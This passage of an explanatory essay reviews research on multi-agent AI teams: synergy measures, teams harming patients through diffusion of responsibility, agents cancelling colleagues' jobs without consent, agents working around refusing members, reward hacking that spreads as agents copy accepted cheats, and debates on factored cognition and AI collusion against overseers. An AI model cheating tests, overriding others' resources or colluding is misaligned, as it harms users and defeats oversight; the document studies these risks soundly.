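For three of the four models, agents succeeded less often when told to think about the others than when given only a persona. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes repeated the same reasoning because 8 had been too low and 9 too high. It identified the contradiction but kept trying to resolve it until Riedl told it to repeat its last guess if it reconsidered more than once. When Maini and colleagues told agents to develop consistent roles, most of their models took longer to find the target.

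### Why synergy is not optimization

Synergy measures how well the parts of a group predict something. A group can be predictable without getting any closer to its goal, so synergy doesn't show how much of the group's optimization came from the interaction between its parts. The Llama 3.1 8B groups passed the pairwise test when Riedl combined all their results, and in most of them the agents had distinct roles. Yet the great majority swung between too high and too low and never found the target.

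A group can also optimize without synergy. In the strategy where nine players never change their guesses, the group always finds the target, which is 5.6 bits of optimization compared with picking one of the 50 possible totals at random. The nine players' guesses carry no information and the tenth player's guesses carry all of it, so the pairwise synergy and the whole-minus-parts score are both zero.

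The measures also describe prediction, not causation. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) explains that the same formulas can support causal conclusions if the data come from suitable interventions, but that observational data alone generally show only predictive ability. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so they did cause the differences in coordination, but nobody varied the synergy itself. Riedl estimated that the third prompt raised success by about 3 percentage points through its effect on early synergy, but the margin of error just reaches zero (p = 0.053). Over whole games, that prompt produced the fewest groups with significant pairwise synergy.

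The measured synergy also depends on the choice of formula. Suppose a light comes on only if two fair coins both land heads. Each coin alone carries 0.31 bits of information about the light, and together they carry 0.81. Under Williams and Beer's redundancy formula, the 0.31 bits are redundant and the remaining 0.50 are synergistic. Another measure, based on how much one could reveal about the light without revealing anything about either coin, gives 0.31 bits of synergy.

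A known flaw in Williams and Beer's formula affects the pairwise test. *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) illustrates it by using two independent coins to predict the pair of outcomes. The formula finds 1 bit of redundancy because it compares the amounts of information without checking that they are about the same thing. If two agents ignore each other and each one's next move depends only on its own last move, each carries 1 bit about the pair's next state, and together they carry 2. The formula counts 1 bit as redundant, which leaves 1 bit of "synergy" even though the agents don't interact.

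Shuffling could correct for this if it kept each agent's own habits intact. Riedl's main text describes the block shuffle that way, but the appendix describes moving whole rounds together for all agents, which also disrupts those habits. Two independent agents with regular habits could therefore still score higher than their shuffled records. Subtracting the behaviour of simple binary searchers is a better safeguard, and it changes the result completely, as these p-values for the pairwise test show.

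| How Riedl calculated the score | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bins, trends removed | Highly significant | Highly significant | 0.099 |
| Three bins, trends removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Three bins, simple searchers' behaviour subtracted | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl argues that the last row is the strictest test and that only the third prompt produces synergy beyond what shared feedback would create. That may be right, but if changing the baseline can reverse which groups appear synergistic, the number of bits is hard to treat as a measure of how much the interaction contributed.

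### The case for information decomposition

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* for using this approach, which both had helped develop, across AI research. They object, fairly, that researchers call results "emergent" or "synergistic" for many different reasons, so the claims can't be compared or properly disputed. For example, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) uses "synergy" for how a team performs compared with its best member, while AgentCARD uses it for a comparison with single-model teams.

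They propose that a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if the parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. This claim is falsifiable and applies to parts of any kind. In one of their examples, the parts are attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. Disabling the most synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than disabling the most redundant ones. In another example, people working with an AI improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

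One objection is that simpler measures would be enough. Riedl and Rosas agree that researchers should keep using them, but point out that ordinary mutual information can't distinguish ten agents that duplicate one another from ten that complement one another. Another objection is that attention heads, groups of agents and human-AI teams have little in common. Riedl and Rosas accept that the mechanisms differ, and say the approach will be worthwhile if it leads to predictions that hold across all three.

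They also acknowledge that the theory leaves researchers to choose what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look and which redundancy formula to use, and that no formula can have all the properties researchers want. They ask researchers to report these choices and to try a second formula that could disagree with the first. They also distinguish detecting synergy from locating it, showing what causes it, controlling it and predicting it.

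I find the argument convincing as a demand for clearer claims, but their summary of the guessing game shows how easily claims can still drift from the evidence. They write that prompting agents to think about one another moves a group "toward synergy dominance". In the original experiment, that prompt mostly produced redundant alignment, and the evidence for more synergy depended on the strictest version of one test.

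### Adding a planner

To apply the method to a system of planner and workers, an investigator would record the planner's messages, the workers' actions and the outcome over many runs, then divide the information about the outcome between the messages and the actions. The planner has to be one of the parts, and the group signal V has to be something that the parts determine. *InconLens* (2026) notes that the planner's messages summarize the state of the whole system, but using them as V can give a positive score even when the workers ignore them. Suppose the planner writes "keep going" for ten rounds and "nearly done" for the next ten, and no worker responds to either message. The planner's earlier messages predict its later ones and the workers' actions don't, so the whole-minus-parts score is positive. Rosas and colleagues warn that any signal unrelated to the measured parts can pass in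 this way if it persists over time.

The split maze, where the planner names the cheese's side and the worker moves, shows what the results would mean. If the worker always obeys, the planner's word alone predicts the move, so there is no synergy, and the pair achieves its full 1 bit of optimization. If the worker instead flips a coin to decide whether to obey or do the opposite, neither the planner's word nor the coin predicts the move alone, but together they determine it, which is 1 bit of synergy. The pair then finds the cheese only half the time, so its optimization power is zero. If we predict success instead of the move, this synergy disappears, because the coin alone determines whether the pair succeeds.

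This method could miss a good planner's contribution. In the guessing game, a planner could tell nine agents to hold numbers that add up to 50 and the tenth to search. That instruction would solve every game, but because it never changes, it carries no information about what happens. The same is true of the planner that assigns one dial of the lock to each worker. An ablation would reveal both planners' contributions.

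An investigator could measure the planner's effect by changing its instructions at random, for example by telling nine agents to hold still in a random half of the games and letting all ten move in the rest. The instruction would then carry information about success, and because the investigator had set it, that information would support a causal conclusion. Real planners write long messages, so the investigator would also have to sort them into a few categories before calculating anything. The choice between two and three bins for the guesses affected the result even in a game where each move was a single number, and there are far more ways to sort paragraphs of instructions.

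## Teams of agents that act less safely than their members

The measures so far attribute task success to parts of a system. A team can also do harm while it succeeds, and different parts may be responsible for the harm and the success. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), several agents shared a limited budget for running computing jobs, with each agent working for a different researcher. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank a colleague's job without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually completed more valuable work than runs without it, so an investigator who scores only completed work would count the interference as a contribution. To locate the harm, the investigator also needs to rank outcomes from least to most harmful and make a second round of comparisons.

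*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.1 working alone with teams of the same model. Both wrote business proposals in response to requests based on real US enforcement cases. On scales from 0 to 1, the teams scored 0.55 higher for business value and 0.48 lower for ethics.

Part of the difference came from refusals. When some agents refused to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Suppose each of ten agents would refuse half the time, independently of the others. One agent alone would produce the harmful proposal half the time, but a team that works around its refusing members would fail to produce it only if all ten refused, about once in a thousand runs. The team would produce harmful proposals more often even though no member had become more willing to do harm.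 In the real teams, refusals explained only about 22 percent of the gap in ethics scores. The rest remained when Shen and colleagues compared only proposals that did what the client asked.

Harm caused by a team has at least three possible explanations, which different experiments can tell apart. The model may be disposed to act that way wherever it is used. The planner may have given an instruction that leads to harm, or left out one that would have prevented it. Or the harm may come from a process that no member is trying to carry out, like the selection by email.

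| Experiment | Disposition in each model | Planner's instruction | Process no member pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one agent the whole task | Harm remains | Harm disappears | Harm disappears |
| Give one agent the planner's instructions | Harm remains | Harm remains | Harm disappears |
| Keep the models and instructions but change who sees what | Harm remains | Harm remains | Harm changes |

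Real cases are rarely this tidy. A model may have a disposition that appears only in company, such as a tendency to copy others, and a test of one agent alone will miss it. (Measuring synergy wouldn't help, since agents can coordinate just as well on a harmful outcome.)

### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a lone agent with a team of nine running on the same model. The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight modules, and eight coders, who could not message one another, built one each.

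The task was to write a program that would catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so the budget covers treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 of them have sepsis, any program that keeps to the budget misses at least half the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to give up.

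With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The same model was safer alone, so the harm can't come from a disposition it shows everywhere.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people in a group often fail to help in an emergency. Here it means that an agent with teammates doesn't step in to stop a harm, although it would if it were working alone. The Mythos teams ran the finished program on real data less often than lone agents, noticed missed patients less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did notice. Some agents left the problem to whoever owned another module, much as Cursor's agents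 of equal rank left hard tasks to others.

The researchers then tried changes to the team. The table shows how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points above the ordinary team.

| Model | Agent alone | Group chat | Safety lead | Safety document | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 |
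| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to edit any file. The manager wrote the safety document, which set out the system's safety requirements, and shared it with the coders before dividing the work. Only using the two together worked reliably across models. A group chat nearly closed the gap for Mythos Preview but had no effect for Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

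Telling all eight coders that each was responsible for safety, and should fix any problem wherever it came from, didn't close the gap either. The safety lead received a similar instruction, so much of the lead's value seems to come from giving the job to one agent. Sharing the document about the safety goal with everyone also wasn't enough. It didn't make agents test the program or discover harm more often, but it probably helped by making each coder more cautious within its own module.

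These results make it hard to separate the effect of a planner's instructions from that of a process no member pursues. The manager never asked for an unsafe program, but it divided the work without making anyone responsible for the whole. The harness contributed because only the manager had an overview, and it could read files but not edit them. Each team used the same model for every role. Making a more careful model the manager would show whether a better planner could fix the problem without a safety lead.

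Across the five models, lone agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. To estimate how much of this gap diffusion of responsibility explains, Srinivasan and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 read the record of each run and mark whether any agent tested the program, whether any noticed harm and whether any tried to fix it. After adjusting for these three behaviours, the difference was 3.9 points, so the behaviours account for 84 percent of the gap. This estimate is less secure than the gap itself because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the behaviours, and something else could have affected both the behaviours and the score. Sonnet also had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its marking, although it had to support every mark with a quotation.

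The three behaviours explained less of the gap on a second task, in which the agents had to build a program that recommends 50 news articles, attracting many views while avoiding misinformation. They accounted for only 16 percent of a 12.4-point gap, and that share could be due to chance. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, although it had the largest on sepsis.

How the teams divided the work may matter more on this task. In Shen and colleagues' version, 30 of 50 lone agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone. Shen and colleagues found that workers tended not to apply constraints that were missing from their written assignments.

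### Blaming one agent

Methods that blame a single agent are hard to apply when responsibility is diffused across a team. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that searches all the agents' steps for the earliest one that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) adds that if a later agent was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake and missed it, that agent is to blame. No agent in the ordinary sepsis team has that job, so the blame falls on whichever coder made the original mistake. Appointing a safety lead would shift the blame to the lead, even if every agent behaved as before.

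*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values to assign blame for failures that happen only when several steps go wrong together. Suppose any one of eight coders could have prevented the harm by running the program. Correcting any one of them prevents it, so each coder appears fully to blame, and the blame adds up to eight failures instead of one. The Shapley value corrects the total by giving each coder an eighth of the blame, but these shares don't show that putting one coder in charge works better than reminding all eight.

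### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

In the sepsis teams, harm came from what agents failed to do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, which agents do actively and can copy. It means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played.

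Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had the wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code that singled out particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An automatic check still labelled any program as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, cheated 7 percent of the time when it worked alone. In teams that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions, 94 percent of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a record is more likely to contain only honest work on problems where agents rarely cheat anyway. When Vaid controlled what the record contained, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating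 rate from 44 to 96 percent for Luna and from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1.

Most of the cheating that happened before anyone had a cheat to copy came from a sentence in the team instructions, rather than from the presence of teammates. The sentence said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

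Once a cheat was in the record, it could spread by showing other agents a method or by suggesting that the group permitted cheating. Permission matters, because adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. But 68 percent is still high, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had read the cheats and rejected nearly all of them. When the record presented a cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents still repeated it, compared with all 84 when the same cheat appeared as a teammate's work.

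The record and the automatic check together work like the program-search loops described earlier. The check scores programs, and the record passes the accepted ones on to later agents. Because one test is wrong, the loop selects programs that cheat. The first agent to find a shortcut can do much of the searching for the rest. Later agents still write their own code, but they no longer have to discover that cheating works.

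Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

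All these agents ran the same model with the same instructions, which suggests that what they saw affected whether they cheated. But apart from the planted agent, the experimenters didn't assign the cheating neighbours. Agents late in a run were more likely both to have a cheating neighbour and to cheat, which may explain some of the 42-point difference. Group size didn't cause the cheating, since only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. Cheating also didn't spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

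Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat gained acceptance. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82 percent copied an accepted one.

The cheating also required a model inclined to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The other models' inclination to copy hardly shows when an agent works alone, so a safety test of single agents would pass a model that cheats almost every time in a team.

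### One agent each or one agent for everyone

Paliskara and colleagues studied groups whose members start with different goals. They compared a single coordinator agent serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.

| Setting and measure | One agent for everyone (%) | One agent per user (%) |
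|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget, share of the best achievable value | 64 | 30 |
| Queue for merging software changes, share of the best achievable value | 92 | 81 |
| Fully booked clinic, urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3 | 70.5 |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. In each scenario, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

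Comparing one agent with many shows that the arrangement matters, but several things differ between the two. A coordinator knows every request, can choose between them, and never waits for a message. The researchers' attempts to repair the teams reveal more about the cause, which differed in each setting.

With the shared budget, the teams had no one to set priorities. In Sonnet 5 teams, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent with four agents to 10 percent with sixteen. Adding a lead told to rank jobs by value made the Claude teams outperform the coordinator when there were four or eight users. In the merge queue, telling Opus 5 agents the priority order worked about as well as adding a lead.

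The personal assistants often placed orders before reading the user's request. The request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94 percent of runs, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent succeeded, compared with 45 percent of plain reruns. When they instead let only a lead check out, 47 percent succeeded. A safety lead had been the best single remedy for the sepsis teams, but it does little when the problem is an unread message.

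At the clinic, agents often avoided displacing routine appointments. Opus 5 tended to book urgent patients for a later day, and Sonnet 5 offered alternatives such as a waiting list. Instructions to book a same-day visit and rules about following up on information raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent, though the coordinator might also have improved with the same instructions. The cause here seems to be a habit of the model that an instruction can correct.

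### Harm without a culprit

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates a process that no member pursues, and does so more cleanly than any of these experiments. Groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. Each agent's prompt included a number, which was either the same for all nine members of a group or different for each. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts and differed only in how the agents were grouped. Agents running on two of the models, Sol and Gemini, chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions, but the groups' results differed markedly.

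Suppose each of nine agents picks service A when its number falls in the lowest third of the range. If the numbers differ, about three agents pick A. If all nine have the same number, all or none of them pick A, so one service gets too many requests and the other gets none. Each agent picks A a third of the time in both cases, so examining the agents one by one would not reveal the problem.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch makes the general case that such processes could be dangerous on a much larger scale. He defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. For example, if one of a group of friends walking to a restaurant wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The person in front may change several times,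 but the group still arrives. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one member.

An ablation would miss this kind of process. Removing any one walker changes nothing, so each appears to contribute nothing to the group's arrival.

Critch's main example is a story about companies that automate management. Companies that don't automate fall behind, while those that do trade more and more with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. In a second version, engineering jobs are automated first. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies instead of being bypassed. All three versions end the same way because competition to produce more acts as a control loop, rewarding whoever takes the next step and leaving the rest behind. Aligning or shutting down one company may therefore not be enough. Critch recommends also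 reducing competitive pressure and building ways to cooperate, as a complement to giving each agent better preferences.

### Whether better members would refuse

Other alignment researchers replied that the harm in these stories still depends on individual choices. At some point, an automated manager has to spend its owners' resources on something that will kill them. A manager that really served its owners would warn them and refuse, and governments with honest AI advisers would have strong reasons to intervene.

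Refusing may also be only a small disadvantage. Suppose a company's growth rate is proportional to the share of its income it reinvests, and one company reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on people while its rivals reinvest 99 percent. By the time the rivals have grown 10,000-fold, the first company has grown about 6,900-fold. Its size relative to theirs has fallen by less than a third, so competition would take a very long time to eliminate it.

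Critch answers that owners may tell their systems to stop consulting them, because consultation slows the company down. Every board would prefer all the others to slow down too, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. The critics consider a system plainly misaligned if it keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants. So the two sides disagree partly about how good a member has to be to count as aligned.

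The experiments give mixed evidence on whether better members are enough to make a team safe. Claude Opus 5.5's refusal to cheat suggests that a team made up entirely of better members would stop the contagion. Shen and colleagues found that replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly eliminated the ethics gap between teams and lone agents on business proposals (from 0.48 to 0.05) and sepsis (from 0.15 to 0.01). On news recommendations, the newer model made lone agents and teams safer by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.14. In Srinivasan and colleagues' teams, later Claude models again showed large gaps on sepsis.

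A few safer members may not be enough to make a team safe. A quarter of the agents in Vaid's networks were honest by design, but when they stayed silent, cheating still spread to 30 percent of the other agents. The consulting teams worked around members that refused. But a safety lead made the sepsis teams much safer for most models, without replacing any member's model.

Members also can't refuse to do harm they don't notice. In the news task, none of the ordinary Mythos Preview teams discovered that its program was recommending misinformation. A better member would have had to look for problems outside its assignment. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assignment is often sensible, because an agent that freely exceeds its instructions can be unsafe in other ways.

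None of these experiments includes a control loop like the one in Critch's stories. The researchers could appoint a lead or rewrite the rules without a competitor gaining from it. A closer test would mix a model that refuses with one that copies, in different proportions, and let users replace any agent that slowed the work down. If harm fell steadily as the number of refusing agents rose, it would be little more than the sum of individual choices. Critch's description would fit better if harm stayed high until nearly every agent refused.

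## Splitting a hard design task among weak workers

Alignment researchers disagree about whether splitting up a dangerous design task could work when the goal is something nobody can design today, such as a machine assembled from individual molecules. Thousands of limited systems would each design a small piece, and people would check every piece. The dispute is mostly about where the search for the design would take place.

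The molecular machine example comes from Yudkowsky, on the sceptical side, in a written conversation with fellow AI researcher Ngo in September 2021. They were discussing what the first developers of very powerful AI could do to stop others from building a version that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's example was to build self-replicating molecular machines that work in the open air and melt the chips that AI runs on. He wasn't proposing to do this; he used it to illustrate the level of ability he thought such an act would need.

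### A machine with six parts

A hypothetical machine illustrates what the two sides disagree about. It has six parts in a row, connected by five joints. Each joint can follow any of 1,000 standards, which fix its shape and electric charge. Once the standards are fixed, a worker can find a part that meets them by trying at most 100 designs. Only one combination of five standards gives a machine that works. Someone who chose everything at random would succeed once in 10²⁷ attempts, so a working machine represents 89.7 bits of optimization, 39.9 from the parts and 49.8 from the joints.

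If a handbook gives the right standards, weak workers need at most 600 tries, because they can find the parts one at a time, like the dials of the lock. *My decomposition of the alignment problem* describes this advantage as letting degrees of freedom add instead of multiply.

Without the handbook, the result depends on what a laboratory can test. Suppose it can test a joint with only the two parts on either side. Each standard then takes up to 200 tries per joint, so testing all 1,000 standards for all five joints takes up to a million tries. A planner with no special knowledge could still organize this work.

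Now suppose that the standards can be checked only by testing the finished machine. There are 10¹⁵ combinations, too many for weak workers to try however hard they work. If a planner immediately names the right one, its 49.8 bits came from an earlier search, as they did for the lock with the hidden grouping.

### People who consult copies of themselves

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem by repeatedly breaking it into smaller ones until someone can solve each piece without knowing about the rest. The best-known idealized version comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person named Hugh receives a question and can ask further questions of a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Each question therefore goes to a copy of Hugh, who can consult more copies. If every copy asks two questions,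 the hundredth level down has 2¹⁰⁰ copies, or about 10³⁰.

Nobody could run such a tree, so Christiano proposed approximating it in rounds. In each round, a person or model answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, a step called amplification. Developers then train a new model to give the team's answers directly, which is called distillation. Each round adds roughly one level to the tree.

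The workers get stronger under this plan, because after the first round each one is a model that has learned to do what a whole team did before. An investigator who examined only a late round would find capable workers whose ability came from selection pressure in the earlier rounds. To test whether splitting a task can replace a strong searcher, we have to keep the worker the same throughout.

### Yudkowsky's objection

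Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, asked how HCH could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. Each copy in HCH works for at most a day, starting with arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky chose this example because no everyday comparison explains the method well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. He doubted that people who had only reached algebra would ever invent it by passing notes to each other.

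Yudkowsky allowed for one exception, in which the copies could carry out the steps of a larger program without understanding it, like a dog trained to operate a computer. In that case, the inventing would happen in the program, and the copies' good intentions would not constrain it. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a person who speaks only English but follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside has no say in its replies.

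In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky described difficult problems as searches for an action whose result scores highly. One speaker in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* concludes from this that the danger lies in the difficulty of the search, although people look for it in the AI that makes the decisions. On this view, giving the planner's job to a committee doesn't make the design easier to find.

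The six-part machine shows where this argument holds and where it doesn't. If only finished machines can be tested, someone or something has to pick one combination out of 10¹⁵, no matter how many workers there are. Being able to test joints separately reduces the search to 5,000 standards, without anyone becoming more capable.

Yudkowsky similarly conceded that a system with no deep understanding of mathematics might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a huge memory of shallow patterns with a very deep search. It would need an outer program to direct the search, as the game-playing system AlphaZero has. He would have changed his research plans at once if a machine-checkable proof could save the world, but he knew of no such theorem. For the acts he considered powerful enough, he expected to need a system that models the real world and plans within it.

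### Christiano's replies

In replies that Yudkowsky printed between the objections, Christiano accepts that well-intentioned parts can make up a harmful whole. But he thinks the harm comes from particular kinds of optimization, not merely from combining the parts. He wants to start with agents too weak to contain the dangerous kinds, combine them in ways that add ability without adding dangerous optimization, and repeat. The supervising system would be at least slightly more capable than the one in training.

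The two also disagreed about how much a system can improve through repetition. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, learned from its own search because search found better moves than the network's first guess. Yudkowsky pointed out that every game also ended in a win or a loss, which showed whether the program was improving. He imagined a Go network that plays a little better when given more time per move, but only up to a limit. Training a second network to imitate the first one's slower play, and repeating the process, would not improve play beyond that limit.

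Christiano agreed that amplification can't beat letting a person think for as long as they like. He expected that even people who each had only a short time would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter. He described the whole dispute as one about the "decomposability of cognitive work" and hoped to settle it with simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

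A tree of copies could also start searching for the wrong thing by accident. Suppose a copy far down ignores its question and sends up an urgent, persuasive message for the person at the top. If the message persuades the copy above, that copy passes it up a level, where it competes with other messages. By the formula for the best of n samples, passing up the most persuasive of a million answers applies about 21 bits of selection for persuasiveness. No copy intended this, just as no agent in the consulting teams meant to select for colleagues who wouldn't refuse.

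Checking each piece may not catch the problem. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but it might also use the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals, and testing the solutions would never reveal this. Christiano's remedy is a more capable overseer with some insight into how the weaker system reached its answer. He called this a hard problem in addition to making amplification work.

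### Drexler's bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks the argument starts from the wrong picture of AI. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) proposed rethinking how superintelligent AI would work, based on the AI systems people had built. According to Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, such AI may take the form of services for specific tasks, which could be easier to control than general-purpose agents, although people could still misuse them.

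In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, Drexler objected to the word "superintelligences" because it treats intelligence as a kind of creature rather than a property of a system. Systems with limited time and resources could be excellent at engineering design, planning, and finding flaws in one another's plans. People could use them to build strong physical defences before less manageable systems arrived.

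Drexler's arrangement therefore doesn't require weak workers. A service that designs molecular joints could do most of the search, and an ablation would show this. The arrangement is meant to have no part that pursues the final outcome. If goal-directedness were measured as in the maze, each service could score high for its subtask and low for what people eventually do with the results.

Yudkowsky answered that many highly capable systems could cooperate against the people who set them up as rivals. He would rather trust one system that thinks only about molecular machines, and never about minds, than a group trained to detect one another's deceptions. He still expected the single-system approach to fail.

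Someone else in the exchange doubted that even a superintelligence could design such machines from published research. The existing measurements fit many possible worlds, so the designer would have to run very many experiments, probably with robotic labour. Those experiments are another contributor, which people arguing over planners and workers tend to leave out. When the laboratory in the six-part example tests the joints one at a time, its results supply all 49.8 bits about the standards, just as the clicks did for the lock.

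### Who chooses the pieces

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that people are bad at dividing problems and that AI systems trained to imitate people would be bad at it too, though he presented the argument as deliberately one-sided. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects the two of them to write a worse contract than an owner who is also a lawyer. He had also seen product designers do far better when they could program and knew the code. Companies would profit from a general solution to this problem, so he takes the lack of one as evidence that good coordination and good interfaces are scarce.

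An engineer who shared this view described teams of ten whose members constantly had to explain things to one another, until they all understood much of the same material. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and only someone who knew about both lasers and algorithms would think of it. Replacing the ten people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project.

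Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about tasks that involve the physical world. But he objects that a large project has to be divisible at every level. If it needs 100 divisions and each has a 99 percent chance of working, the whole project has a 37 percent chance of working.

Critics replied that companies are a poor guide because economists mostly explain waste in organizations by their members' conflicting interests, whereas copies of one model could share a goal. Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still lack information about one another. Another participant gave the example of housemates who trusted each other but spent hours every week during the pandemic negotiating what each was allowed to do. They then set a price of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching covid.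 The price ended most of the negotiation because nobody had to work out how much an outing mattered to someone else.

Wentworth did accept that AI differs from companies in one way, because a developer can work out a good procedure once and give it to every copy of a model, whereas a company has to train each employee. He was less convinced by the argument that a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ copies could use strategies unavailable to any company, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

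In *Factored Cognition*, a series of essays, Rafael Harth tries to define what makes something a subproblem and not just part of a larger problem. Harth proposes that a subproblem has a short solution, counting only the information that the larger problem needs. If a chess player spends an hour thinking about her next move, no brief summary will cover everything she has learned. But if she works out what happens when she moves her bishop to a certain square, she may only have to remember that the move is terrible.

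Large programs work the same way. At 50 lines an hour, a 900,000-line program would take 18,000 hours, or six weeks for 100 programmers working 30 hours a week. Harth thinks this estimate is at least 20 times too low, because each line gets harder to write as the program grows. Three teams can avoid much of the extra work if each needs only a short description of what the others' code does.

Harth's measure and Wentworth's worry concern different things. In the six-part machine, each joint has a very short solution, because specifying which standard it should follow takes only 10 bits. But if only the finished machine can be tested, nobody can find that solution by working on the joint alone. A division that gives each piece a short solution is useful to the workers once they have it, but it may still be hard to find, and its pieces may still be impossible to solve separately.

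### Ten minutes for each programmer

Both sides cite an experiment from late 2018 in which people solved programming problems in relay. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The problems required some mathematical insight as well as code, and would have taken one player 20 to 90 minutes. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

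One relay went through 41 players without success. They made good progress, but one line of the code had a mistake that nobody found in ten minutes. On another problem, the answer was off by only one part in a hundred million.

Wentworth treats the result as a clear failure of factored cognition. A participant had told him that players kept repeating one another's work until someone, usually the same person, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. If that happened often, the relay found a strong worker instead of spreading the search among players. A critic of Wentworth's had predicted something similar before anyone played. He expected a relay to take more than 50 times as long as one person on a five-hour problem, and thought that on a 45-minute problem the fifth player might ignore the first four and solve it alone.

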